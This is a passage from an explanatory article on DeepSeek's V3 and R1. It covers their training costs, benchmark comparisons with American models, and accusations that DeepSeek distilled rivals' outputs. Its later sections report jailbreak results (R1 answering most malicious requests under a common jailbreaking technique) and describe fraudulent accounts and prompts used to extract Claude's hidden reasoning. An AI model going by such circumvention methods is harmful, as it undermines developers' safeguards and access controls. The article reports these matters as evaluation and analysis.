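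That is six to fifteen times the famous figure, but far below $1.6 billion. The estimate is rough because it assumes that DeepSeek divided its money as these companies did. Denain and Wu have only three companies to compare, and their ratios are uncertain. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for much of MiniMax's training costs, and without it the company's ratio falls to 12.2%. Z.ai's spending figure covers rented computing but not the company's own hardware.

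Staff may also account for a larger share of costs at DeepSeek than at MiniMax or Z.ai. *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* (Lyons, 2025) quotes an earlier Epoch AI analysis in which research staff account for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing a model, hardware for 47% to 67%, and energy for the rest. If staff made up 49% of the cost, the top of V3's cost range would rise to about $114 million.

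A lower figure is also plausible, because a company that follows the leaders can learn from their publications and products which ideas work, and so should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's ratio fits this, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. In a separate essay on whether smaller developers can keep up, Epoch AI observes that both Chinese companies still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. DeepSeek also invented several of V3's methods and had to test them itself, so the argument for a lower figure is weaker in its case.

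### Comparing like with like

American developers seldom say what their cost figures include, which makes it hard to compare one final run with another. Sam Altman said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, and Amodei once gave $100 million as the typical cost of a model. Lyons points out that neither explained the calculation. He estimates that running 30,000 GPUs for 50 days at $3 per GPU-hour would cost $108 million, so Altman might have meant the final run alone, or he might have included experiments and salaries. Lyons also notes that American companies have an incentive to report high costs, which help them raise money and discourage competitors, while DeepSeek has an incentive to report low costs, which let it present its engineers as unusually good.

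Amodei later gave a more useful number, saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. That is several times V3's cost, but far less than a billion dollars.

Epoch AI estimated that the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a much larger model from early 2025, used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The middle of these ranges gives about 185 million GPU-hours, 66 times V3's total, and a cost of roughly $390 million. OpenAI's total computing bill for 2024 was far larger. Press reports based on investor documents put it at $3 billion for training and $1.8 billion for serving customers, plus research computing that Epoch AI took to be worth another $2 billion. The documents dated from September 2024, so these figures were partly projections.

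Amodei concluded that DeepSeek's total spending as a company was "not vastly different" from that of American AI laboratories, but this is doubtful for OpenAI, the biggest American developer. If DeepSeek really had 50,000 Hopper chips, renting them all for a year at $2 an hour each would cost $876 million, about an eighth of OpenAI's $6.8 billion. A realistic price for the H20s would be lower, which would widen the gap. Amodei was right, however, that DeepSeek had spent vastly more than $6 million.

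The table below separates the three levels of cost. "Reported" means the company or its head gave the figure, and "estimated" means outsiders calculated it, sometimes from leaked or reported accounts. The rows cover different periods, so they can be compared only roughly.

| | Final training run | Development cost | Company spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek: V3 | $5.576 million, at an assumed rent (reported) | $33 million to $81 million, from other companies' ratios (estimated) | $1.6 billion for servers and $944 million to operate them, partly for High-Flyer (estimated); annual total unknown |
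| DeepSeek: R1 | $0.294 million on top of V3 (reported) | Unknown | Same as for V3 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A few tens of millions of dollars (reported) | Unknown | $9.7 billion in 2025 (estimated) |
| OpenAI: GPT-4.5 | $390 million (estimated) | Unknown | $6.8 billion in 2024 for computing alone (estimated) |
| MiniMax: all models released in 2025 | $32 million (estimated) | $190 million for R&D computing and all staff in nine months (reported) | $314 million in nine months (reported) |
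| Z.ai: all models released from late 2024 to September 2025 | $27 million (estimated) | $255 million for R&D computing and all staff in six months (reported) | $312 million in six months (reported) |

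## How close the models came, and whether the cost was unusual

V3's $5.576 million training run was remarkable only if the model was nearly as good as its American rivals and models that good normally cost much more to train at the time. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 roughly matched GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and R1 roughly matched o1. Later tests by the US government confirmed R1's scores on exam questions but scored it much lower on practical software work. V3's cost was low, but probably not far below the industry's trend.

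### V3 against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* compares the finished V3 assistant with two American models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 22 measures. V3 scored higher than GPT-4o on 20 and higher than Claude on 16. The table below gives half of the results, including most of those where V3 trailed.

| Test | V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.5 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
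| GPQA Diamond (postgraduate science) | 59.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts, in English) | 24.9 | 38.2 | 28.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (obscure facts, in Chinese) | 64.8 | 59.3 | 51.3 |
| FRAMES (questions about long documents) | 73.3 | 80.5 | 72.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 90.2 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles) | 40.5 | 33.4 | 36.3 |
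| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 |
| Aider-Edit (changes to existing code) | 79.7 | 72.9 | 84.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code in several languages) | 49.6 | 16.0 | 45.3 |

V3's largest leads were in mathematics, probably in part because DeepSeek had fine-tuned it on solutions derived from an internal version of R1. V3 was weakest in English factual knowledge, answering 24.9% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o.

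In programming, V3 did best on contest problems, which are short and self-contained. Claude was well ahead at repairing real software, which requires navigating a large body of code that other people wrote. DeepSeek acknowledged this gap, and Amodei, whose company makes Claude, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained "much better" at real-world coding.

Some of V3's wins mean little. It beat Claude by 0.2 points on both MMLU and a corrected version of that test, but elsewhere in the report DeepSeek treats gaps of 0.3 or less as ties. DeepSeek also tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, although OpenAI had released a newer one in November. The Claude version it tested was more recent, from October.

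### R1 against o1

*DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for both R1 and o1 on 11 measures:

| Test | R1 | o1 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 90.8 | 91.8 | o1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5 | 75.7 | o1 |
| SimpleQA | 30.1 | 47.0 | o1 |
| Codeforces (programming contests), percentile | 96.3 | 96.6 | o1 |
| Codeforces, rating | 2,029 | 2,061 | o1 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 53.3 | 61.7 | o1 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 92.2 | 90.2 | R1 |
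| LiveCodeBench | 65.9 | 63.4 | R1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 49.2 | 48.9 | R1 |
| AIME 2024 | 79.8 | 79.2 | R1 |
| MATH-500 | 97.3 | 96.4 | R1 |

OpenAI's o1 won six of the 11 comparisons, but two of those wins came from the same Codeforces contests scored in different ways, so each model won five of the ten separate tests. The margins favour o1, which led by 16.9 points on SimpleQA, 8.4 on Aider-Polyglot and 4.2 on GPQA, while R1's largest lead was 2.5 points. The year's two AIME papers contain 30 problems in total, so R1's lead of 0.6 points there is less than a fifth of one problem.

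DeepSeek tested R1 itself but took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because o1 is hard to access from mainland China. The two companies may therefore have tested their models under different conditions.

Developers also choose which results to publish, and they have an incentive to choose flattering ones. For this reason, Epoch AI thought o1 was probably still slightly better than R1 overall, but that the two would be comparable for most purposes.

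The table also leaves out some of R1's weaknesses. DeepSeek wrote that R1 could not use tools such as search engines and calculators and was worse than existing models at producing output in a fixed structure. DeepSeek had also done little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because they take a long time to score.

R1 came close to o1, the best reasoning model on sale, but it did not reach the frontier. OpenAI had already shown o1's better successor, o3, in December 2024, a month before R1's release, although the public could not use it yet.

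### Checks on DeepSeek's scores

A model can score well on a test because its training text contained the questions. DeepSeek searched its data for ten-word sequences that also appeared in test questions or answers, and removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. It admits that this method misses paraphrases. V3's training text ran to July 2024, several months after students took AIME 2024, so discussions of those problems could have passed the filter.

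The 2025 contest makes a cleaner test because it took place after R1's release. DeepSeek reports results for one 15-problem paper, given here as percentages:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 79% | 80% |
| R1 | 80% | 75% |
| V3 | 39% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 13% |

R1's score held up well on the new paper. V3's fell by almost half, and its lead over GPT-4o shrank from 30 points to 9. V3's training data may have included some of the 2024 problems in some form. But the new paper has only 15 problems, each worth almost 7 points, so a few harder problems could also explain the drop.

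Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better answer, provided early evidence from outside the company. On 24 January 2025, four days after its release, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental version of Google's Gemini in a ranking that adjusts for the length and formatting of answers, which can sway voters. The ranking measures which answers people like, and most visitors do not ask questions hard enough to separate the best models.

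### The US government's evaluation

The most thorough independent tests came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025, summarises the results. CAISI tested R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and a later model, V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

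The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every test. The gap was widest in software engineering and in cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting security flaws, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a later report on a Moonshot model, includes these scores:

| Test | R1 | V3.1 | gpt-oss | Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
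|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 26.7 | 36.7 | 42.2 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 16.7 | 40.0 | 49.5 | 46.9 | 73.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 25.4 | 54.8 | 42.6 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 87.5 | 89.0 | 85.5 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 82.7 | 82.2 | 77.7 | 83.8 | 87.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 72.6 | 79.3 | 71.2 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 75.0 | 86.2 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 91.8 |
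| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 58.3 | 77.6 | 72.9 | 66.7 | 91.9 |

These results cannot show how far R1 trailed American models in January 2025, because the American models in the table came out four to seven months after it. They are more useful as an independent check on DeepSeek's published scores, and they confirm that R1 could answer difficult exam questions. CAISI gave R1 72.6 on GPQA, compared with the 71.5 DeepSeek had reported, and 87.5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with DeepSeek's 84.0.

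On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI measured a score of 25.4 for R1, about half the 49.2 that DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek used the Agentless framework, which leads the model through a fixed series of steps, while CAISI ran the model as an agent that decides for itself what to do next. NIST has since noted that CAISI's scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, supporting software and token limits. The low score is therefore not evidence that DeepSeek misreported its result, but it does suggest that R1 could repair a good deal of software under close guidance and was much worse at working alone. This fits DeepSeek's admission that R1 could not use tools.

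V3.1 allows a fairer comparison with the American models because it came out in August 2025, the same month as GPT-5 and OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss. It trailed GPT-5 on all eight tests in the table, narrowly in general knowledge and by a wide margin in cyber tasks. But it beat gpt-oss on six of the eight, a result left out of NIST's summary.

### Objections to the evaluation

The evaluation had a political purpose as well as a technical one. It came out of President Trump's AI Action Plan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as a comparison of American AI with "adversary AI" in which American AI "dominates". Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called it a political hit piece. Hartford develops open models, including Dolphin, so he has a stake in how people see them.

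Hartford objected that nobody outside CAISI can reproduce results from private benchmarks. This is a weakness, but developers cannot train on private tests. The main finding does not depend on them, since V3.1 also trailed on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, which are public. Having CAISI choose the tests also guards against selective reporting by developers. When CAISI evaluated a later DeepSeek model on a set of benchmarks fixed in advance, the model looked about six months further behind than on the tests DeepSeek had picked, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

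He also complained that CAISI had compared DeepSeek with no other open models, but the comparison included gpt-oss, which is open. His description of DeepSeek's models as "slightly worse on certain benchmarks" is fair for the knowledge tests but not for Cybench, where GPT-5 solved 73.5% of the tasks and V3.1 solved 40%.

The security results drew the most attention. CAISI tested the models with a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Hartford attributed this to DeepSeek spending less on safety training, and he thought open models in general would do badly.

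DeepSeek's own tests support NIST on the size of the problem and show that R1 was far behind o1 in resisting misuse. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that, under jailbreaking, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time and o1 12.1%. Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5 72B did so 29.7% of the time, so not all open models had R1's weakness. R1's rate fell to 4.3% when DeepSeek added the separate filter it uses in its own service, but people who download the model have to build that protection themselves.

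### How many months behind

How far V3 lagged depends on which dates one compares. By release date, it trailed GPT-4o by seven months and the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by six.

Amodei compared training dates instead. In late January 2025, he wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier and that DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December. The gap is about 7 to 10 months, and he described V3 as close in performance to American models that much older. Training dates give a longer lag than release dates if DeepSeek released V3 sooner after training than Anthropic released Sonnet, which seems likely.

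*Anthropic CEO*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, objected that Amodei had mixed up two models. The Claude that was clearly better at coding was the October 2024 update, but the training dates he gave were for the original. The objection has some merit. DeepSeek's table also uses the October version, so V3's narrow losses there were to a model that had been out for two months. V3 would probably have done better against the original Sonnet.

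Willison questioned Amodei's dates for Sonnet's training. Nine to 12 months before Amodei's essay was roughly January to April 2024. However, Sonnet's own answers put the end of its training data at April 2024, and the data would normally end before training starts. If Anthropic began training after April, the lag was closer to six or seven months. But models' answers about themselves are often wrong, so this is weak evidence against the account of Amodei, who heads the company that trained Sonnet.

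Epoch AI compared V3's base model with models from the leading laboratories, and its "best guess" was that DeepSeek trailed by about six months in software efficiency, meaning how much ability a developer gets out of a given amount of computing. This is slightly different from what Amodei estimated. Epoch AI did not publish a calculation.

Despite these differences, all the estimates for V3 fall between six and ten months. R1 followed more quickly, appearing four months after OpenAI first announced o1 and five weeks after the 17 December version of o1 in DeepSeek's table. Amodei judged that R1 had essentially replicated o1, as one would expect from his crossover argument.

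### Amodei's trend calculation

AI developers reach any given level of ability more cheaply each year because training methods, software and chips all improve. Amodei argued that V3's cost was what this trend would predict. His calculation has three steps:

1. The cost of training a model of fixed ability falls about fourfold a year. By early 2025, a model equal to Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should have cost a third or a quarter of what the originals did.
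2. V3 was weaker than those models by a factor of about two. That is, the developers of the older models could have matched V3 with half the training they actually used.
3. Multiplying the two factors gives 4 × 2 = 8, so a run about eight times cheaper than those of a year before would be normal.

If Sonnet's "few $10M's" means $30 million, the trend predicts an eighth of that, $3.75 million, and V3's run cost more. V3 would be exactly on trend if Sonnet had cost $44.6 million. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that". He thought the new and important fact was that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected saving.

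Amodei competes with DeepSeek, so he had an interest in this conclusion. The calculation also rests on several numbers that outsiders cannot check, including the cost of Sonnet. He declined to give an exact figure for that cost and did not say whether it covers only the final training run, as DeepSeek's figure does.

### Testing the assumptions

The time between the models is the easiest assumption to correct. Amodei allowed about a year for costs to fall, but by his own account Anthropic trained Sonnet only 7 to 10 months before DeepSeek trained V3. The general formula is:

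expected saving = (yearly fall in cost)^(months ÷ 12) × (difference in ability)

If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by a factor of 4^(7/12) = 2.2 in 7 months and 4^(10/12) = 3.2 in 10 months. Doubling these factors to account for the difference in ability gives an expected saving of 4.5 to 6.3 times, somewhat less than his figure of eight. V3 would then be on trend if Sonnet had cost between $25 million and $35 million, which is a natural reading of "a few $10M's".

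The yearly rate is much less certain. Amodei's guess was fourfold a year. In 2020 his team had published an estimate of 1.68-fold a year, which covered better algorithms but not better hardware, and he thought progress had sped up a good deal since. He also pointed out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4, did better on almost every test and sold for about a tenth of the price, which is a fall of about 6.3-fold a year. But the price of using a model also depends on how much profit each company takes, so it is a poor measure of training costs.

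Amodei's estimate that V3 was weaker by a factor of two is also a guess, though he considered it generous to DeepSeek. On his illustrative curve, ten times the budget adds 20 percentage points on coding tasks, so twice the budget adds 6. V3 trailed Claude by 8.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, which would make the factor nearly three. But V3 led Claude by 4.3 points on Aider-Polyglot, and it scored higher than GPT-4o on nearly every benchmark. Amodei called such numbers a crude average that hides the strengths and weaknesses of particular models.

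The table below shows how much these two assumptions matter. It gives what Sonnet would have had to cost for V3 to be exactly on trend, assuming Anthropic trained Sonnet 8.5 months before V3, the middle of Amodei's range. If Sonnet cost more than this, V3 was cheaper than the trend predicts.

| Yearly fall in training cost | If V3 was as good as Sonnet | If V3 was weaker by a factor of two |
|---|---|---|
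| 1.68-fold (2020 estimate, algorithms only) | $8 million | $16 million |
| 4-fold (Amodei's guess) | $15 million | $30 million |
| 6.3-fold (from the fall in prices) | $21 million | $41 million |

Suppose Sonnet's cost of "a few $10M's" means $20 million to $50 million. If V3 was as good as Sonnet, it was cheaper than the trend in almost every case. If it was weaker by a factor of two and costs fell fourfold a year, it was between 1.5 times more expensive than the trend and 1.7 times cheaper. Even under the assumptions most favourable to DeepSeek, that Sonnet cost $50 million and costs fell at the slowest rate, V3 was only about six times cheaper than the trend.

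So Amodei was too confident that V3 did no better than expected. DeepSeek may well have been ahead of the trend by a factor of about two, which would be a considerable achievement for its engineers. But the calculation doesn't support the much larger gap that people saw in January 2025, when they compared $6 million with billions.

Later American models also support Amodei's broader point. He predicted that American companies would soon reach similar costs through the same general progress, without needing to copy DeepSeek. Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b took slightly fewer GPU-hours to train than V3. In CAISI's tests, gpt-oss beat R1 on five of the eight benchmarks in the table above, including all three that covered cyber tasks and software. By August 2025, a training run of this size was no longer unusual for a model of R1's ability, though OpenAI may have used its larger models to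 help train gpt-oss, which would add a cost that the GPU-hours don't include.

### The price of using R1

R1 was also cheap to use. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens and OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) lists R1's "cut-rate pricing" alongside V3's training cost as a cause of the fall in technology shares. A model can be expensive to train and cheap to use, or the reverse, because a developer pays for training once, whereas the price per token has to cover the chips and electricity that produce each answer, plus any profit.

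Epoch AI attributed most of the price gap between R1 and o1 to profit margins, and did not think R1 was inherently much more efficient. It thought DeepSeek was selling R1 at close to its running costs while OpenAI was adding a large markup to o1. This is an inference, because OpenAI does not publish what o1 costs to run, and Epoch AI could not rule out that R1 was somewhat cheaper to run. Whatever the reason for its lower price, R1 was no slower than o1, and Epoch AI considered it the better product for customers.

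The price of an answer depends on how many tokens the model writes as well as the price per token, and reasoning models write a lot. On 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, R1 used an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8%. GPT-4o used an average of 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. At DeepSeek's price, R1's reasoning cost about 2 cents per problem. The same number of tokens from o1 would have cost 53 cents, but o1 may have needed more or fewer.

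In 2025, CAISI compared what models cost to reach a similar level of performance. Across 13 benchmarks, one of the American models cost 35% less on average than V3.1, DeepSeek's best model. Eight months after R1 had heavily undercut o1, DeepSeek's best model was no longer the cheapest way to get that level of performance. Hartford objected that NIST had given no method for its claim that DeepSeek's models cost more "per token", but NIST's claim was about the cost of completing the tasks. A model with a low price per token can still cost more if it needs many more tokens to finish a task.

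## How much DeepSeek owed to the leading labs

DeepSeek matched GPT-4o and o1 after OpenAI had built them, and matching an existing model is usually cheaper than building the first one. A follower already knows that the result is possible and can read what others have published about how to get there. It can also train its own model on the leading model's answers, a technique called distillation. American companies and government agencies have accused DeepSeek of this since January 2025. If they are right about V3 and R1, OpenAI paid for part of the research behind the two models, and they are weaker evidence that a lab could get that far alone for the same money.

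### Knowing that it can be done

Research is expensive partly because most ideas fail, and a lab that doesn't know whether its goal is reachable has to decide how many failures to pay for. OpenAI removed most of that doubt for competitors working on reasoning models in September 2024, when it announced that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering. It also published charts showing that o1's accuracy on AIME rose with more computing, both during this training and when answering questions.

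OpenAI did not publish the training algorithm, the questions or the scoring method. Apart from a few full examples in the announcement, it showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

DeepSeek therefore still had to find a method, and some of its attempts failed. Its first paper on R1 describes two of them, one that used a second network to score each step of the working and one that searched a tree of possible next steps, as Go programs do. Many outside researchers suspected at the time that o1 used a similar method. The method that worked was simpler, and DeepSeek already had its main part, the GRPO algorithm, which it had introduced in a paper on mathematical reasoning in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. The announcement may well have persuaded DeepSeek to put more effort into this line of work.

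V3 owed less to this kind of knowledge. By late 2024 several companies had models at about GPT-4o's level, so it was already clear that another could build one.

### Published methods

V3 draws heavily on public research. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, the type of network V3 uses, and published an early large language model built from a mixture of experts, as V3 is. The idea of predicting several tokens at once came from Meta. In 2022, OpenAI researchers published a version of the gap-filling exercise used to train V3.

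R1 also builds on earlier work. Guo and colleagues start from findings that models solve harder problems when prompted to work step by step, and that they improve when they learn from examples of such work. DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, a simplified form of PPO, which OpenAI published in 2017.

DeepSeek could not have got started without this work, at least not with about 150 staff. But every other developer could read the same papers, so the papers don't explain why DeepSeek did better than most.

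The leading labs now publish less about their models. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training method. DeepSeek has published much more, and other developers learn from it in turn. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, says in Scientific American that R1 may have inspired almost all the work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025.

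### Training on another model's answers

A developer can distil a rival's model without seeing its parameters. It sends the model many questions, saves the answers and fine-tunes its own model to produce similar ones. As the Washington think tank CNAS explains in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a stronger model can also write out its reasoning for another to learn from, or remove errors and duplicates from a training set. It can also grade a weaker model's answers during reinforcement learning, which is most useful where no simple program can check the result, such as a translation of a large piece of software into another programming language.

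Many developers train models on another model's outputs with permission. OpenAI sells distillation tools to its business customers, and DeepSeek trained several small models on R1's answers. But OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' outputs to build competing models, so the dispute is about both permission and how much DeepSeek gained.

Training a model on another model's outputs can improve it considerably. When DeepSeek added examples derived from its internal version of R1 to the fine-tuning data for its older model, V2.5, that model's score on MATH-500 rose by 8.6 points. Both models were DeepSeek's, but the technique works the same way with outputs from a competitor's model.

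### The evidence of early 2025

Two days after the fall in Nvidia's shares, OpenAI told reporters that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, made the same accusation. Bloomberg reported that in the autumn of 2024, security researchers at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, noticed people they believed to be connected with DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software send requests to its models.

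The Microsoft report is the most relevant of the three because the timing fits V3 and R1. But neither company published its records, and traffic alone doesn't show what the recipient did with the text. Some of the traffic could have been ordinary testing, since DeepSeek compared V3 with GPT-4o on 22 measures.

Users found another kind of evidence by asking V3 what it was. It often answered that it was ChatGPT, including five times out of eight in one informal test. These answers show that V3's training text contained some output from OpenAI's models, but not how it got there. A model's statement about itself is a prediction of likely text, and by 2024 the web contained many conversations in which a chatbot introduced itself as ChatGPT. V3 could have learned the phrase from those. Google's Gemini had similarly once told Chinese users that it was a chatbot from Baidu. A lab that was distilling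 on purpose could also have deleted the name from its data with a simple search.

Theft of OpenAI's model itself is a separate possibility. University of Virginia analysts, writing in NSDPI's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), could not rule it out but thought it unlikely, because files of that size are hard to steal and there were no secondary signs of a theft. They suggested looking for distillation by measuring how closely one model's language resembles another's. Even a close resemblance would not prove distillation, because text from the web could have produced it.

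### DeepSeek's answer to the referees

DeepSeek gave its fullest reply in September 2025, when *Nature* published the revised R1 paper. The company's researchers told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that V3's base model had been trained on web text, including whatever AI-generated text was there. The longer edition of the paper adds that some web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that DeepSeek had not deliberately included such text in V3's pre-training.

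The referees couldn't check this directly, because DeepSeek did not publish its training data. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, told Nature he could not be completely sure R1 had learned nothing from OpenAI's examples. He thought it probably hadn't needed to, since other labs had tried the recipe and got very good results from reinforcement learning alone. Sun found the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". The other labs' results show that DeepSeek's method is enough to produce strong reasoning, but they can't confirm what DeepSeek did in 2024.

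R1-Zero had no worked examples to copy during its reinforcement learning, so it could have picked up another lab's reasoning only through V3's base model. DeepSeek says V3's pre-training text ends in July 2024, two months before o1's public release. If that date is right, R1-Zero cannot have learned from o1. It still came within two points of the finished R1 on AIME 2024 in the R1 paper's results, so the examples that DeepSeek added later, whoever wrote them, can have contributed very little to R1's mathematics.

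DeepSeek also repeated the experiment on a small mathematics model that Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before o1. After reinforcement learning, the model did much better on AIME than Alibaba's own fine-tuned version.

The origin of R1's other abilities is less certain. On Aider-Polyglot, the test of code in several languages, R1-Zero scored 12.2 and R1 scored 53.3. On Arena-Hard, where GPT-4 judges answers to difficult requests from users, the score rose from 53.6 to 92.3. These gains came in the later training stages, which used hundreds of thousands of fine-tuning examples. DeepSeek says its own models and staff produced them. However, V2.5 wrote many of the examples for V3, some of V3's examples went into R1, and nobody outside the company knows exactly what V2.5 was trained on. DeepSeek's denial to the referees concerned OpenAI's reasoning examples, so it doesn't establish where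 the other examples came from.

### Anthropic's accusations

The accusations of 2026 are much more detailed, but most of them concern later models. In February, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected outputs. The same month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with its model Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the labs had gone through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

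Anthropic attributed about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, less than 1% of the total, and said it had traced accounts to specific researchers there. Some prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given and write it out step by step. This is a way to get usable reasoning from a model whose developer hides it. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. DeepSeek had a clear use for such a grader, since the networks that scored R1's helpfulness had proved easy to exploit and a stronger grader is harder to exploit.

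Anthropic did not mention V3 or R1. In September it sharply raised its figures in a report, which EconoTimes summarises in *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The daily averages in this table are the totals divided by the number of days, and all the totals are minimums.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 | Period of the September figure | Average per day |
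|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | not listed | | |
| Alibaba | not accused | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | not accused | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | not accused | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

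By this count, DeepSeek sent Claude about 80 times as many requests in two weeks of July 2026 as in the whole campaign that Anthropic described in February. Better detection may explain part of such increases. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that in June Anthropic had counted nearly 29 million exchanges for Alibaba between April and June, far fewer than its September total for an overlapping period.

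Anthropic competes with all these companies. It also campaigns for export controls on chips, and cited distillation as a reason to keep them. Outsiders can't inspect the internet addresses, payment methods and account data on which it based its attributions. Still, Anthropic is unlikely to have invented traffic on this scale, especially as OpenAI and Google described similar campaigns.

Anthropic wrote that the labs' progress depended "in significant part" on American models. Klein, speaking for Anthropic, told Fox News that the gains were substantial but that the company could not quantify them precisely.

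### How much the copied text could have been worth

CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. It argues that even a third of that would exceed R1's whole fine-tuning set "by orders of magnitude". It takes its figure for that set, 6.4 billion tokens, from Epoch AI.

The comparison doesn't work for DeepSeek. A third of the tokens would be 8 to 21 times R1's fine-tuning set, which is one order of magnitude, and DeepSeek's share was far below a third. At Lambert's rate of roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, 150,000 exchanges contain 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's set. The July 2026 figure would come to more than 100 billion tokens at the same rate, though the exchanges may have been shorter.

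CNAS also reasons that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for experienced companies to go to such trouble if distillation weren't paying off. That is fair, but it shows only that the benefit exceeded the cost, which was small. At $15 per million output tokens, the price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek's exchanges in the February count would have cost less than $60,000.

Measuring how much the copied text helped DeepSeek would require training the same model twice, with and without that text. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the models nor the data, and that such runs would now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores don't help much either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in mathematics and software than on abstract puzzles, but this could be because practical skills are easier to copy, or because Chinese developers chose to use their limited computing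 on skills that customers pay for.

### The charge against V3 and R1

On 8 September 2026 the US government extended the accusation to DeepSeek's V3 and R1. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI said DeepSeek had trained both models using distillation from American models. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

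The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly used for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But eight of the 12 came out after R1, beginning with Claude 3.7 in February 2025. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, both after the period the agencies give. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available in time. The other two, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't exactly match the name of any OpenAI product.

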